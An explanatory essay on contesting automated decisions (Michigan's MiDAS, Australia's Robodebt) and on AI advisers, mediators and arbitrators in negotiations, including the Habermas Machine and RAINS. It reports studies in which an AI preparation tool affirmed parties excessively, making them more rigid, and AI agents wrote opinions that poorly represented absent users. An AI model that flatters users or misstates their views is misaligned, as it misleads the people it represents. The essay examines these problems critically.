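A group challenge can help people who never appealed. Claimants sued Michigan in April 2015 and reached a settlement in February 2017 that committed the agency to review automatic fraud findings. The agency decided to review all its findings from the MiDAS period. Thousands of people had a penalty cancelled without filing anything, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

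Compensation took much longer. Another group sued in 2015, and in 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court excluded everyone from whom the state had first taken money before 9 March 2015. The parties settled for $20 million in 2022, according to the state attorney general's announcement, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

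A federal judge did not allow a lawsuit on behalf of up to 67,740 people to proceed as a class action. The judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures were unconstitutional, but found that its flaws had harmed people in different ways. Some had never received a notice, others had ignored one, and wage averaging affected only some of them. Recording the rule behind each finding would make it easier to group people with the same complaint, but it would not show who had read the notices, which the judge thought had to be determined person by person.

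Group cases are also expensive. Robodebt's victims sued in 2019, and the first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. They appealed after a public inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Administration and legal costs could add as much as A$73.5 million, about 13% of the new deal's total, based on figures in SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. But most people's individual claims would have been too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

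Outside auditors can find errors that no appeal would raise. In July 2015 Michigan's Auditor General criticised how the agency handled undeliverable mail, which people who never received their letters could hardly have complained about. Auditors can also examine a sample of files before anyone proves a personal loss. However, they usually cannot order refunds, and an agency may dispute their findings. When the US Department of Labor objected to automated fraud decisions, Michigan's director replied that federal rules did not forbid them.

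The government set up an inquiry into Robodebt only in August 2022, two years after the scheme had ended. The inquiry's budget was about A$30 million, small compared with the money wrongly taken. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating a permanent body to audit automated decisions, and that independent experts be able to inspect the rules behind them. It also recommended that agencies stop collecting disputed debts unless the law expressly allowed it.

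A standing auditor could act on early appeals instead of waiting for a scandal. For example, five successful appeals against the same rule could trigger a check of 200 other files and pause debt collection until the auditor reported. Some checks would find nothing and delay the recovery of genuine debts. In Australia, this trigger would probably have led to a check in 2017, before most of the unlawful debts were raised.

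## Shared models and AI advisers in negotiations between states

If the two provinces that share a river were independent states, they would have to agree between themselves how to check any AI used in the talks. The checks they need depend on who controls the AI.

### Private advisers, shared tools and neutral bodies

The downstream state might have a private AI adviser that studies its neighbour's past statements and suggests offers. The state's negotiators need to trace each suggestion to its sources and assumptions so that they can reject bad ones. The upstream state sees only the offer, which it can refuse without knowing how it was chosen. Citizens of the downstream state have a better claim to see the adviser's record, because their government is bargaining over their water. But publishing the record during the talks would also reveal it to the upstream state.

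The two states might instead share a tool, such as a model of the river in which both can change the figures. Each state then needs to confirm that the other is using the same version and data, and to test its own assumptions in private. If the downstream state ran 40 scenarios in which it received between 41% and 44% of the water, a shared log of those runs would roughly reveal the least it would accept. Giving each state its own copy of the model keeps its runs private, and matching hashes would show that the copies are identical.

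A neutral body, such as an international research institute, could also run the model and report to both states. Each state would need to know whose data the institute used, which forecasts it chose and who paid for the work. Even an honest institute can produce a biased result if one government gives it inflated figures. The states would also need a way to order a new run, for example through a joint committee.

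### The seabed mining model

In the 1970s, about 150 countries negotiated a treaty on the law of the sea. By 1978 they had settled roughly 90% of the disputed issues, but not what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep ocean floor. Nobody had ever run such a mine commercially, so delegates were arguing about hypothetical profits.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J.D. Nyhart, had built a computer model of a hypothetical mine's costs and revenues, but had not designed it for the talks. The team's funding came through a US Department of Commerce programme, and American companies hoped to mine, so other countries had reason to be suspicious.

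Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the financial negotiations, set up a group of financial experts. They needed a common set of assumptions and agreed that the MIT study was the best available. Users of its model could vary the fees, royalties, engineering conditions or discount rate and see how a mining company's rate of return changed.

India wanted companies to pay a fee for mining rights and the United States refused, but both compromised after reviewing the model, according to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. The handbook puts India's proposed fee at $60 million per site, payable five years before a mine would earn anything. The delay makes the fee much more expensive. If investors require a return of 15% a year, then by the time the mine opens it must recover:

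$60 million × 1.15⁵ ≈ $121 million

The Indian delegate reconsidered after seeing how the fee would affect a mine's finances. The Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, learned from the model that a mine could afford some initial fee.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used models, including this one. When a model appears independent and credible, delegates can say that the analysis "convinced" them and change position without "conceding" to an opponent. This makes compromise easier, but a biased model with a good reputation could have the same effect, so delegations need to be able to check the model's assumptions themselves.

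Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, describes a common pattern in which policy-makers leave each side's technicians to discuss the models among themselves, then either accept the results at face value or ignore any that don't suit them. Samarasan warns of a "false aura of objectivity", because technicians have interests too. Samarasan's remedy is for all parties to accept the use of a model, understand it at some level and feel that the process belongs to them. Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, distinguish between models given to the parties and models the parties build themselves.

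A simple model can help negotiators compare options. In the mid-1980s, American regulators, environmental groups and engine manufacturers negotiated penalties for engines that failed an emissions standard. An official observing the talks built a spreadsheet that estimated how many manufacturers would not comply and what they would pay. He brought his computer to the last session and had tested more than 30 possible penalty structures by the end. The environmentalists had insisted on one formula, but found that several would achieve what they wanted.

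Negotiators could not use the seabed model to settle whether companies owed poorer countries anything for minerals outside any nation's territory. In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, Sebenius (1984) concedes that models may be irrelevant where basic values clash. He recounts that negotiators did agree on the financial terms, but the United States rejected the results.

A further agreement in 1994 set aside most of the detailed payment terms. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, later hired MIT to model payments again, as described in MIT's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022). In February 2019, MIT experts presented a comparison of four economic models to the Authority's working group, according to an Authority briefing note (2022). Several models give delegates more to question than one does, because they can ask why the results differ. A later presentation,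 *Financial Payment System for Deep Sea Mining of Polymetallic Nodules* (Roth, Kirchain and Moore, 2023), covered approaches to "fairness" and how sensitive rates are to cost assumptions. Financial terms were still contentious at the Authority's 30th session, according to ICAS's *Moratoriums vs. Mining*.

### The acid-rain model behind the 1994 sulphur protocol

In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, a cause of acid rain, by 30%. They did so without an integrated model, as *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out. A uniform cut is easy to understand, but it ignores where the sulphur falls and how much each country's cut costs.

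The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria with members from both sides of the Cold War, built a model called RAINS that took account of both. It linked each country's emissions to the places where the sulphur landed, the damage it did there and the cost of preventing it. During the talks on the 1994 protocol, modellers ran RAINS in "optimization" mode, according to IIASA. In simplified form, this means finding the national cuts *r*ᵢ that

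minimise Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ), subject to Σᵢ *t*ᵢⱼ(*E*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) ≤ *D*ⱼ for every area *j*

Here *E*ᵢ is country *i*'s emissions, *C*ᵢ is the cost of its cut, and *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of its emissions that lands in area *j*. *D*ⱼ is the most sulphur that negotiators will accept there. They based these limits on critical loads, the amounts that ecosystems can absorb without significant damage.

Suppose two countries, A and B, each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake receives 30% of A's emissions and 20% of B's, or 50 units in total, and the negotiators want to reduce this by 15. Cutting one unit of emissions costs 2 in A and 1.5 in B. If both countries cut by 30%, they reach the target at a cost of 105. The cheapest solution is for A to cut 50 units and B none, which costs 100.

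Suppose that cuts in A actually cost 2.4 a unit. The cheapest plan is then for B to cut 75 units and A none, at a cost of 112.5. A 20% change in one estimate moves the whole burden from one country to the other. In practice, the cost per unit rises as a country cuts more, so the shift would be less abrupt, but A still has a reason to exaggerate its costs and B has a reason to check them.

Governments supplied and corrected national data for the RAINS model. Delegations could also compare it with two other models, one from Imperial College London and one from the Stockholm Environment Institute. All three used the same European monitoring programme's estimates of where sulphur travels, so agreement among them could not show that those estimates were right.

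The RAINS model changed what governments bargained about. The 1994 protocol based its targets on what ecosystems could tolerate and set different cuts for different countries, though governments still negotiated over the figures and deadlines. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of talks on a major environmental agreement.

IIASA also credits RAINS with keeping negotiators from being sidetracked by minor scientific details. But such details can decide who pays, as the difference between 2 and 2.4 did in the example. *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, by Suutari, Amann and colleagues at the institute, examines how errors carry through the model. The British government funded the analysis, which came years after the 1994 protocol, so delegates could not use it to judge how far to trust the model's figures.

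IIASA later became the designated modelling centre for the wider air pollution convention and reports regularly to the convention's negotiators, according to an IIASA overview. This gives governments a known institution to question and repeated chances to correct a mistake.

### AI advisers for one side

Most current projects build advisers for one side. SWP's *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an early example, a pilot in which a German research institute worked with Germany's foreign ministry to predict votes in the UN General Assembly. The institute considered the results too vague at that stage and warned against leaving political value judgements to an AI system.

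The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has developed a simulator of a Ukraine–Russia peace agreement to support Western diplomats. According to a summary of The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), the simulator draws on 374 peace agreements, data from experts playing negotiation games and specialists' views on trade-offs. It evaluates possible outcomes for territory, security, justice and economics, and offers AI "advisers" modelled on historical leaders. In tests, some AI systems were more "escalatory" than others, so a diplomat who receives aggressive advice needs to know which system produced it and whether another would give the same advice.

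The 374 agreements provide few close precedents for a negotiation described in detail. If a diplomat describes agreements by four yes-or-no features, there are 16 combinations, with an average of 23 agreements in each. With eight features there are 256 combinations, and the average falls below two. A diplomat should therefore ask to see the particular agreements behind an estimate. The summary describes what the simulator does but gives no evidence that it has improved a real negotiation.

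In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) imagines an adviser that runs thousands of simulated talks and reports that a package of proposals "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent". If the chance was 50% before, it could rise to 67% or 84%, depending on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. Running more simulations would not make the figure much more reliable. Ten thousand runs can estimate an AI counterpart's acceptance rate to within about one percentage point, but they do not show whether the real government would behave like its simulated version.

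Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center are studying such problems in the MOVE 37 project. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports on a panel where Charlie Posniak, one of the researchers, listed three difficulties: the parties' strategies change as they react to each other, some parties deliberately misrepresent their positions, and it is unclear what counts as success when many parties are involved. The project plans tools for research, analysis, strategy and live support during talks, along with ways to evaluate them.

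Some of these tasks are much easier to check than others. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, told the panel that negotiating the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics had involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and that AI could have helped map the countries' positions. A negotiator can check such a map by tracing each entry to a comment. There is no such source for a prediction of what a government will accept next month, so the negotiator may learn that it was wrong only after making the offer.

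### What humanitarian negotiators wanted

Aid workers who negotiate access to people in war zones have tested AI advice more directly, though they deal with armed groups as well as governments. In *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) designed AI support with 32 experienced negotiators. They interviewed 14 about their work, then had 15 compare ChatGPT with a purpose-built interface that helped them analyse a case and explore options.

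The negotiators preferred tools that showed possible compromises and the risks of each over tools that recommended a strategy. Showing the compromises and risks also makes the advice easier to contest. If an AI system recommends offering a local commander two aid convoys a week, the negotiator can accept or reject the advice. If it also predicts that a third convoy would probably make the commander demand a share of the food, the negotiator can ask a colleague in the area whether that is true.

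The participants tolerated occasional errors and biases because they already checked information with their peers. Such checking depends on a negotiator's expertise, so a beginner may be less able to catch mistakes. Some participants doubted that the help was worth the extra work and uncertainty. The study recorded the judgements of a small group of volunteers and did not measure whether either tool led to better agreements or safer deliveries.

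*Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 fill in standard planning templates 30 times for each case. On one template, its answers had an average similarity of 0.93 to those of practitioners, where 1 is the closest match. The researchers treated this as a sign of accuracy, but the score compares the general meaning of two texts, so contradictory statements such as "The commander controls the road" and "the commander no longer controls the road" could score as very similar. Getting the same answer in all 30 runs would not show that it was true either.

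In interviews, 13 negotiators raised concerns about confidentiality, Western bias, and what the organisations that give them their mandate would think of AI. Confidentiality is a serious concern because a leak could endanger the negotiators and others involved. Ma and colleagues suggest running open models locally, which would keep case files away from a commercial provider.

### What to open, seal or keep private

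States that share an AI tool have to decide who may see each part of its record. For the river talks, they might sort it like this:

| Item | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| River flows, rainfall and crop data | Open to both states | Each can correct the other's errors. |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Open to both states | Each can run the model with different assumptions. |
| Results presented in joint sessions | Open to both states | Both are relying on them. |
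| Priorities that a state gives the tool in confidence | Sealed for later inspection | An inspector can check that the tool used them correctly. |
| The tool's full log | Sealed for later inspection | It contains both states' confidential inputs. |
| A private adviser's prompts and suggestions | Never shared with the other state | They reveal strategy, but auditors at home may need them. |
| Fallback positions | Never shared | They stay useful in the next negotiation. |

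A state can seal an item by depositing a cryptographic commitment with an outsider, so that it cannot change the item unnoticed. The states should agree beforehand who may open the sealed record, what kind of complaint justifies opening it, and how much the inspector may report. They might let the inspector say only whether the tool used the inputs it received. In 1990, Samarasan listed protection for sensitive data and privileged access for neutral parties among the possible features of negotiation software.

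Sealing cannot protect a secret that the other side can calculate. Suppose an AI mediator asks each state for its minimum share and divides the remaining water equally. If *a* is the upstream minimum and *b* the downstream minimum, both in per cent, the upstream state receives:

*u* = *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2 = (100 + *a* − *b*)/2

The mediator proposes 55% for the upstream state. The downstream state knows the rule and its own minimum of 35%, so it can solve 55 = (100 + *a* − 35)/2 for the upstream state's minimum, *a*, which is 45%. Encryption could not have prevented this, because the downstream state saw no part of the sealed record and used only information it was entitled to have.

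The rule also rewards lying. If the upstream state claims a minimum of 55% instead of 45%, the proposal rises to 60%. An inspector who read the record could confirm that the mediator had used the number it received, but not that the state had reported it honestly.

Each state would be safer telling the tool which months or crops matter most to it, but not the minimum share it would accept. The tool would then sometimes propose terms that one state could not accept, which would take up some of the negotiators' time. But a state that reveals its minimum may not be able to recover its bargaining position.

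### Public records and confidential talks

Citizens also have an interest in how their governments reached an agreement. *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* (Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard, 2025) argues that international organisations keep records secret long after disclosure has stopped being risky. After the UN Security Council adopts a resolution, for example, the public can read the final text but not the drafts that explain why a particular phrase was kept. Without reliable records, speculation and conspiracy theories can take their place.

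One proposal is to publish agendas, non-sensitive minutes and successive drafts with changes marked, 6 to 12 months after talks close. Each document would carry its date, its origin and links to the previous and next versions. An organisation that withheld material would have to record that it existed and give a reason for withholding it. Any AI system used to help draft text would have to be independently tested, and its prompts, outputs and audit logs would have to be kept.

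Cafiero and colleagues accept that negotiators need privacy during talks so they can try out compromises without committing themselves in public. In July 2023 delegates to the International Seabed Authority cut the live stream of their meeting and continued in private, as the Press Herald reported. They were trying to decide how to handle mining applications in the absence of environmental rules. A delegate who proposed a compromise on camera might have had to defend it at home before knowing whether anyone else would accept it.

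Waiting a year to publish solves less of this problem when the same governments negotiate repeatedly. SWP considers it a basic principle of diplomacy that negotiations never end, because changed conditions can reopen a settlement. Two states that divide a river's water this year may have to divide it again after a drought, and an old draft could show how much one of them had been willing to concede. Negotiators who expect publication may also move their frankest exchanges to phone calls, which would make the archive less informative.

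Cafiero and colleagues argue for openness but do not test whether publication increases trust. The proposal is most convincing for organisations such as the UN and the EU, whose drafts lead to rules that bind many people. For a ceasefire or a river treaty between two rivals, a longer delay seems justified if someone outside the negotiating team can review it.

A government can keep a record of its AI use without publishing it. A negotiator might ask a private AI adviser, "What is the least we could accept?" Publishing that prompt would do far more damage than publishing a draft that both sides had already seen. A parliamentary committee or national auditor could inspect the prompts in confidence and hold the government to account without informing its rival.

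Published drafts would become material for AI advisers. Slunkin proposes training such systems on declassified archives and simulating counterparts from their past positions and negotiating styles. A large foreign ministry could use a public archive to model a small country's concessions clause by clause, while the small country might lack the staff to do the same. Cafiero and colleagues want funding for translation and for small states to help curate the records, so that openness does not entrench such inequality. Small states would probably also need help with the analysis.

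## AI mediators that draft proposals for opposing parties

An AI mediator, unlike a private adviser, writes text for all parties, so if it gets one party's views wrong, the mistake can end up in the draft they all discuss.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that drafts statements a divided group might accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants deal only with the machine, like parties who sit in separate rooms while a human mediator moves between them.

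### From opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on groups of about five people. It works as follows:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
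3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. If a majority prefers one candidate to each of the others, it wins. If no candidate does, the method compares the sizes of the majorities.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. People rank these themselves, and the same voting method picks one.
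6. Everyone criticises the chosen statement in private. The machine writes new candidates with the critiques in view, and the group ranks the results and chooses between the best new statement and the old one.

People vote only on the few statements chosen by a simulated election, which uses predicted votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences instead of eliciting them directly. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute the high support for the machine's statements mostly to the simulated election.

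### What the groups preferred

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a participant who acted as mediator and earned a bonus if their statement won. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

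People chose the statement revised using the critiques over the original 64–68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whichever statement came later, Tessler and colleagues had 50 more groups compare revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. The groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

The critiques also gave the minority more influence. The researchers placed every text on a scale from disagreement to agreement and calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinion is at +1 and the minority's is at −1, the statement moves from 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 to 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A member of the majority might object that the minority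 gained more than its share of influence, although the groups as a whole preferred the revised text.

People's own opinions moved toward the majority slightly more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

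The participants were discussing public policy and had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a province that accepts the wrong draft of a river treaty loses water.

### One wrong prediction

Suppose an AI mediator drafts three proposals for the parties to talks over a river: the upstream province (A), the downstream province (B) and a fishing cooperative (C). Draft X gives each province a fixed share of the water. Draft Y adds a release of water for the spring fish run. Draft Z has a joint commission set the shares each year.

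| Party | Predicted ranking | True ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| B | Y, X, Z | Y, X, Z |
| C | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X |

In the predicted rankings, A and C prefer X to Y, and all three prefer X to Z, so X wins. The mediator presents X as the draft with the broadest support.

A trace lets the cooperative see that the mediator predicted it would rank X first. The cooperative had written that its members needed "predictable water in spring", and the model took this as support for fixed shares. With the cooperative's true ranking, B and C prefer Y to X, and all three parties prefer Y to Z, so Y wins. Anyone can check this by recounting three votes, without knowing how the model works. Without a trace, the cooperative could say only that it dislikes X, which would sound like a complaint about being outvoted.

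Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing people these predictions so they can correct them, and having the system ask a question when it is unsure. They warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who express themselves most naturally in another language or in non-standard English. To keep priorities confidential, each party to a negotiation should see only its own predicted ranking, and a neutral inspector could do the recount.

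People may not correct what an AI writes for them, even when they can. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users. Users can edit everything their agent submits, and a weekly email points out something to review. Of 91 users whose opinions came from the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one.

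Some of the others may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the agents represented people poorly. Opinions the agents wrote without consulting the user resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. A mediator should therefore ask each party to confirm its predicted ranking before the count rather than wait for a complaint.

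### Challenging a clause

A party may accept the choice of draft and still object to one sentence in it. Zaghouani, whose method for tracing clauses to contributors can supply the evidence, also proposes a procedure for such objections:

- A participant can flag any clause that misrepresents their contribution, with an explanation of up to 100 words.
- Everyone gets three challenges per round. Members of under-represented groups get more, for example 3 + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of participants.
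- The system offers two or three other wordings.
- Unresolved disputes go to a human facilitator. The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours.
- Facilitators can veto any output if they record their reasons. If enough participants object, for example 20% of those active, the group must reconsider.
- A randomly selected set of participants reviews the final text, and after revisions the whole group votes on it.

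In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out their main point, vehicles that can carry wheelchairs. One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks a better wording from three that the system offers.

The formula gives each of the 12 people 3 + 2 × 0.94 = 4.88 challenges, which an organiser would have to round. The extra challenges are of limited help to them. If the facilitator sides against them, forcing the group to reconsider takes 20% of the 200 people, or 40, so the 12 would need 28 allies.

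The time limit could also be a problem. Zaghouani estimates that facilitators would need about four hours for their review with 5,000 participants and more than 24 hours with 50,000. Nobody has yet tested whether the design works or whether participants would find it fair.

### AI and human mediators in a dispute

The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that people can endorse. In a dispute over money or blame, a mediator also has to find terms that both sides will accept. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people each play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by an AI model. The buyer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey and wanted a refund. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none.

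The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where they could have spoken, and the human mediators did so at 7%. The AI suggestions were also more specific in the published examples. One AI mediator proposed returning a jersey for a full refund and having both sides post neutral updates to their reviews, while a human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise.

Such trades can greatly raise the two sides' combined score. Each side divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered to it. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its review online. Suppose a seller gives 20 points to avoiding the refund and 55 to having that review removed. If they trade the refund for the review's removal, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller 55, for a total of 112. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, the buyer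 gets 14 and the seller 20, for a total of 34.

The evidence that AI mediators produced better deals is weaker. Compared with human mediators, they seemed to raise the two sides' combined points most where there was more to gain from trading, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke, but there was no significant drop in negativity after a human mediator spoke. However, another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's ratings only moderately well at best.

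Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points. That makes good trades easier to find, but a real negotiator may refuse to reveal so much. Hale and Gratch also note that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people or to comparisons with trained mediators.

### Preparing one party before the talks

Mediators often speak to each party alone before a joint meeting. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for these conversations and compared it with professional mediators. The participants were 38 students preparing for a dispute with two imaginary roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. One part of the system talks to the student, another predicts the student's preferences, a third checks each message before it goes out, and the last writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint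 meeting.

The system predicted preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals' messages. Students attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues after talking to the AI, and less after talking to a person. This suggests that the AI's frequent affirmation made students more rigid, when preparation is meant to make them more flexible.

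Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Bergen and Kraus did not test whether either version led to better agreements, because no joint meeting took place.

The system's report to the human mediator also needs a check. Bergen and Kraus warn that it may misrepresent a party's interests, and they rely on the mediator to review it, but the mediator wasn't in the conversation. If the system showed the report to the party first, the party could correct a line such as "flexible about guests" in a minute.

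### Dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

People on opposing sides of a war have also used an AI-supported process. For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, from April to July 2024. More than 100 peacebuilders took part. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza held separate dialogues and then a joint one.

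Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software estimated the missing votes. It then selected answers that had support across the groups, and a language model turned these into polished statements, with the aim of keeping the participants' own words. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants took a final vote.

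Mistrust between the sides shaped the design. Participants had to be confident that the other side could not tilt the result, even if it sent more people. One of the two selection methods therefore ranked each answer by its support in the group that liked it least:

*a*ₘᵢₙ(*s*) = the lowest value of *a*(*s*, *G*) across all groups *G*

Here *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with answer *s*. Suppose one side has 80 participants and the other 20. If 90% of the larger side and 30% of the smaller side agree with an answer, it has 78% support overall but scores only 30%. An answer that 70% of each side agrees with scores 70% and ranks higher.

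The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and each statement had the support of at least 84% of participants on every side. Support was this high partly because the method selected answers likely to be supported on all sides. The participants were also already working for peace. Konya and colleagues describe their work as a case study, and it had no comparison group to show what the participants would have agreed on without AI.

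The final vote was the best feature for contestability. Estimated votes and a language model shaped the statements, but people could reject the finished wording themselves.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

An arbitrator's award binds the parties, and courts usually overturn it only on narrow grounds, so what the parties can check beforehand is especially important. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The system learned from more than 1,500 past awards, according to the lawyer Sinnott. Both sides must agree to use it. Otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* explains.

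The parties upload their claims and evidence, and the system summarises this material. Each party can confirm that the summary is right or send corrections. The system then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator may revise or reject it before issuing a decision. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) considers it useful to let parties review the summaries because parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator has not understood their case.

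The parties can point out errors in the AI arbitrator's summary of their dispute, but they do not see its draft award, according to AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work that the builder ordered by email. If the summary leaves out the email, the subcontractor can point this out. If the summary is correct but the draft wrongly concludes that the contract required a signed order, only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is issued.

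The AAA could let both sides comment on the draft's reasoning, but that would add time and encourage the losing side to reargue the case, which partly defeats the purpose of a quick procedure for small claims. As a quicker safeguard, the arbitrator could record a provisional view before opening the draft. Akin Gump reports that the AAA plans to extend the system to larger claims, where a round of comments would be easier to justify.

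### Agreement that hides a conflict

One objection to AI mediators is that a system built to maximise agreement will avoid whatever people disagree about. All the parties to the river talks might endorse "the water will be shared fairly", then discover in the first dry summer that they meant different things. According to Zaghouani's summary of his critique, the philosopher Alessandro Volpe argues that deliberation should not aim at consensus.

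Low and colleagues found some evidence that group statements written to win broad support can be harder to act on. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions, and had two AI judges rate how easily someone could act on each statement, on a scale from 1 to 5. The website's own method, which looks for broad support, scored 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A single prompt asking a language model to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, respectively.

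It is less clear that specific statements must lose support, because the two judges disagreed. The judges also compared each method's statements with a simple baseline's and decided which represented the participants better. One judge preferred the specific statement in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87%.

Defenders of the Habermas Machine reply that common ground can include an honest account of a disagreement. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues gave the example of a statement saying that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that developers could change the machine's instructions so that it highlights disagreement. That may not be enough if the simulated vote then picks a draft that plays the disagreement down. Zaghouani would require every draft to contain a line naming the unresolved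 conflicts, which seems safer because no vote can remove it.

People who never meet may also agree on a text without coming to trust each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that this could undermine the agreement when the parties have to carry it out. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. For the river talks, this could mean using the mediator to prepare drafts for a meeting rather than replace the meeting.

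### Misstated views

Parties can also misstate their views to get a better draft, as when a province exaggerates the least water it would accept. This is easiest when the mediator adds up scores. Suppose the three parties rate two drafts, V and W, out of 10:

| Draft | A | B | C | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| W | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

V wins 20 to 18. If C claims that V deserves 0 and W deserves 10, W wins 22 to 18. Rankings remove the advantage of exaggerating. A and B both prefer V, so V wins two votes to one however strongly C says it prefers W.

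Rankings also make C's earlier correction about drafts X and Y believable. Given how A and B ranked the drafts, C's vote could only decide between X and Y, so falsely claiming to prefer Y would have hurt C.

Rankings can still be manipulated. Suppose A's true ranking is X, Y, Z, B's is Y, X, Z, and C's is Z, Y, X. Y wins because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. If A falsely ranks Y last, X beats Z, Z beats Y and Y beats X, all by two to one. A tie-break then decides the winner, which may be A's favourite, X, or its least favourite, Z.

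In the Habermas Machine, people influence the predicted rankings only through what they write, so the effect of a lie is hard to foresee. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that people may still learn to manipulate the result with repeated use. A government with a copy of the model could test it for bias, but it could also try thousands of wordings in private to find one that tilts the result in its favor.

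People mislead human mediators too, and the other parties can still reject a draft based on a lie. Tessler and colleagues call for testing AI mediators by trying to trick them and for developing ways to detect insincere input, but they do not solve the problem.

### Who chooses the rule

The operator can change which draft wins by changing the selection rule, even if nobody's views change. In the table, V has the higher total, but W wins if the rule picks the draft whose lowest score is higher. The peacebuilders' rule is similar and gives each side something close to a veto. A rule based on totals favours whatever most people like. Neither rule is neutral, and an operator who had seen the scores could choose the one that gave the result it wanted.

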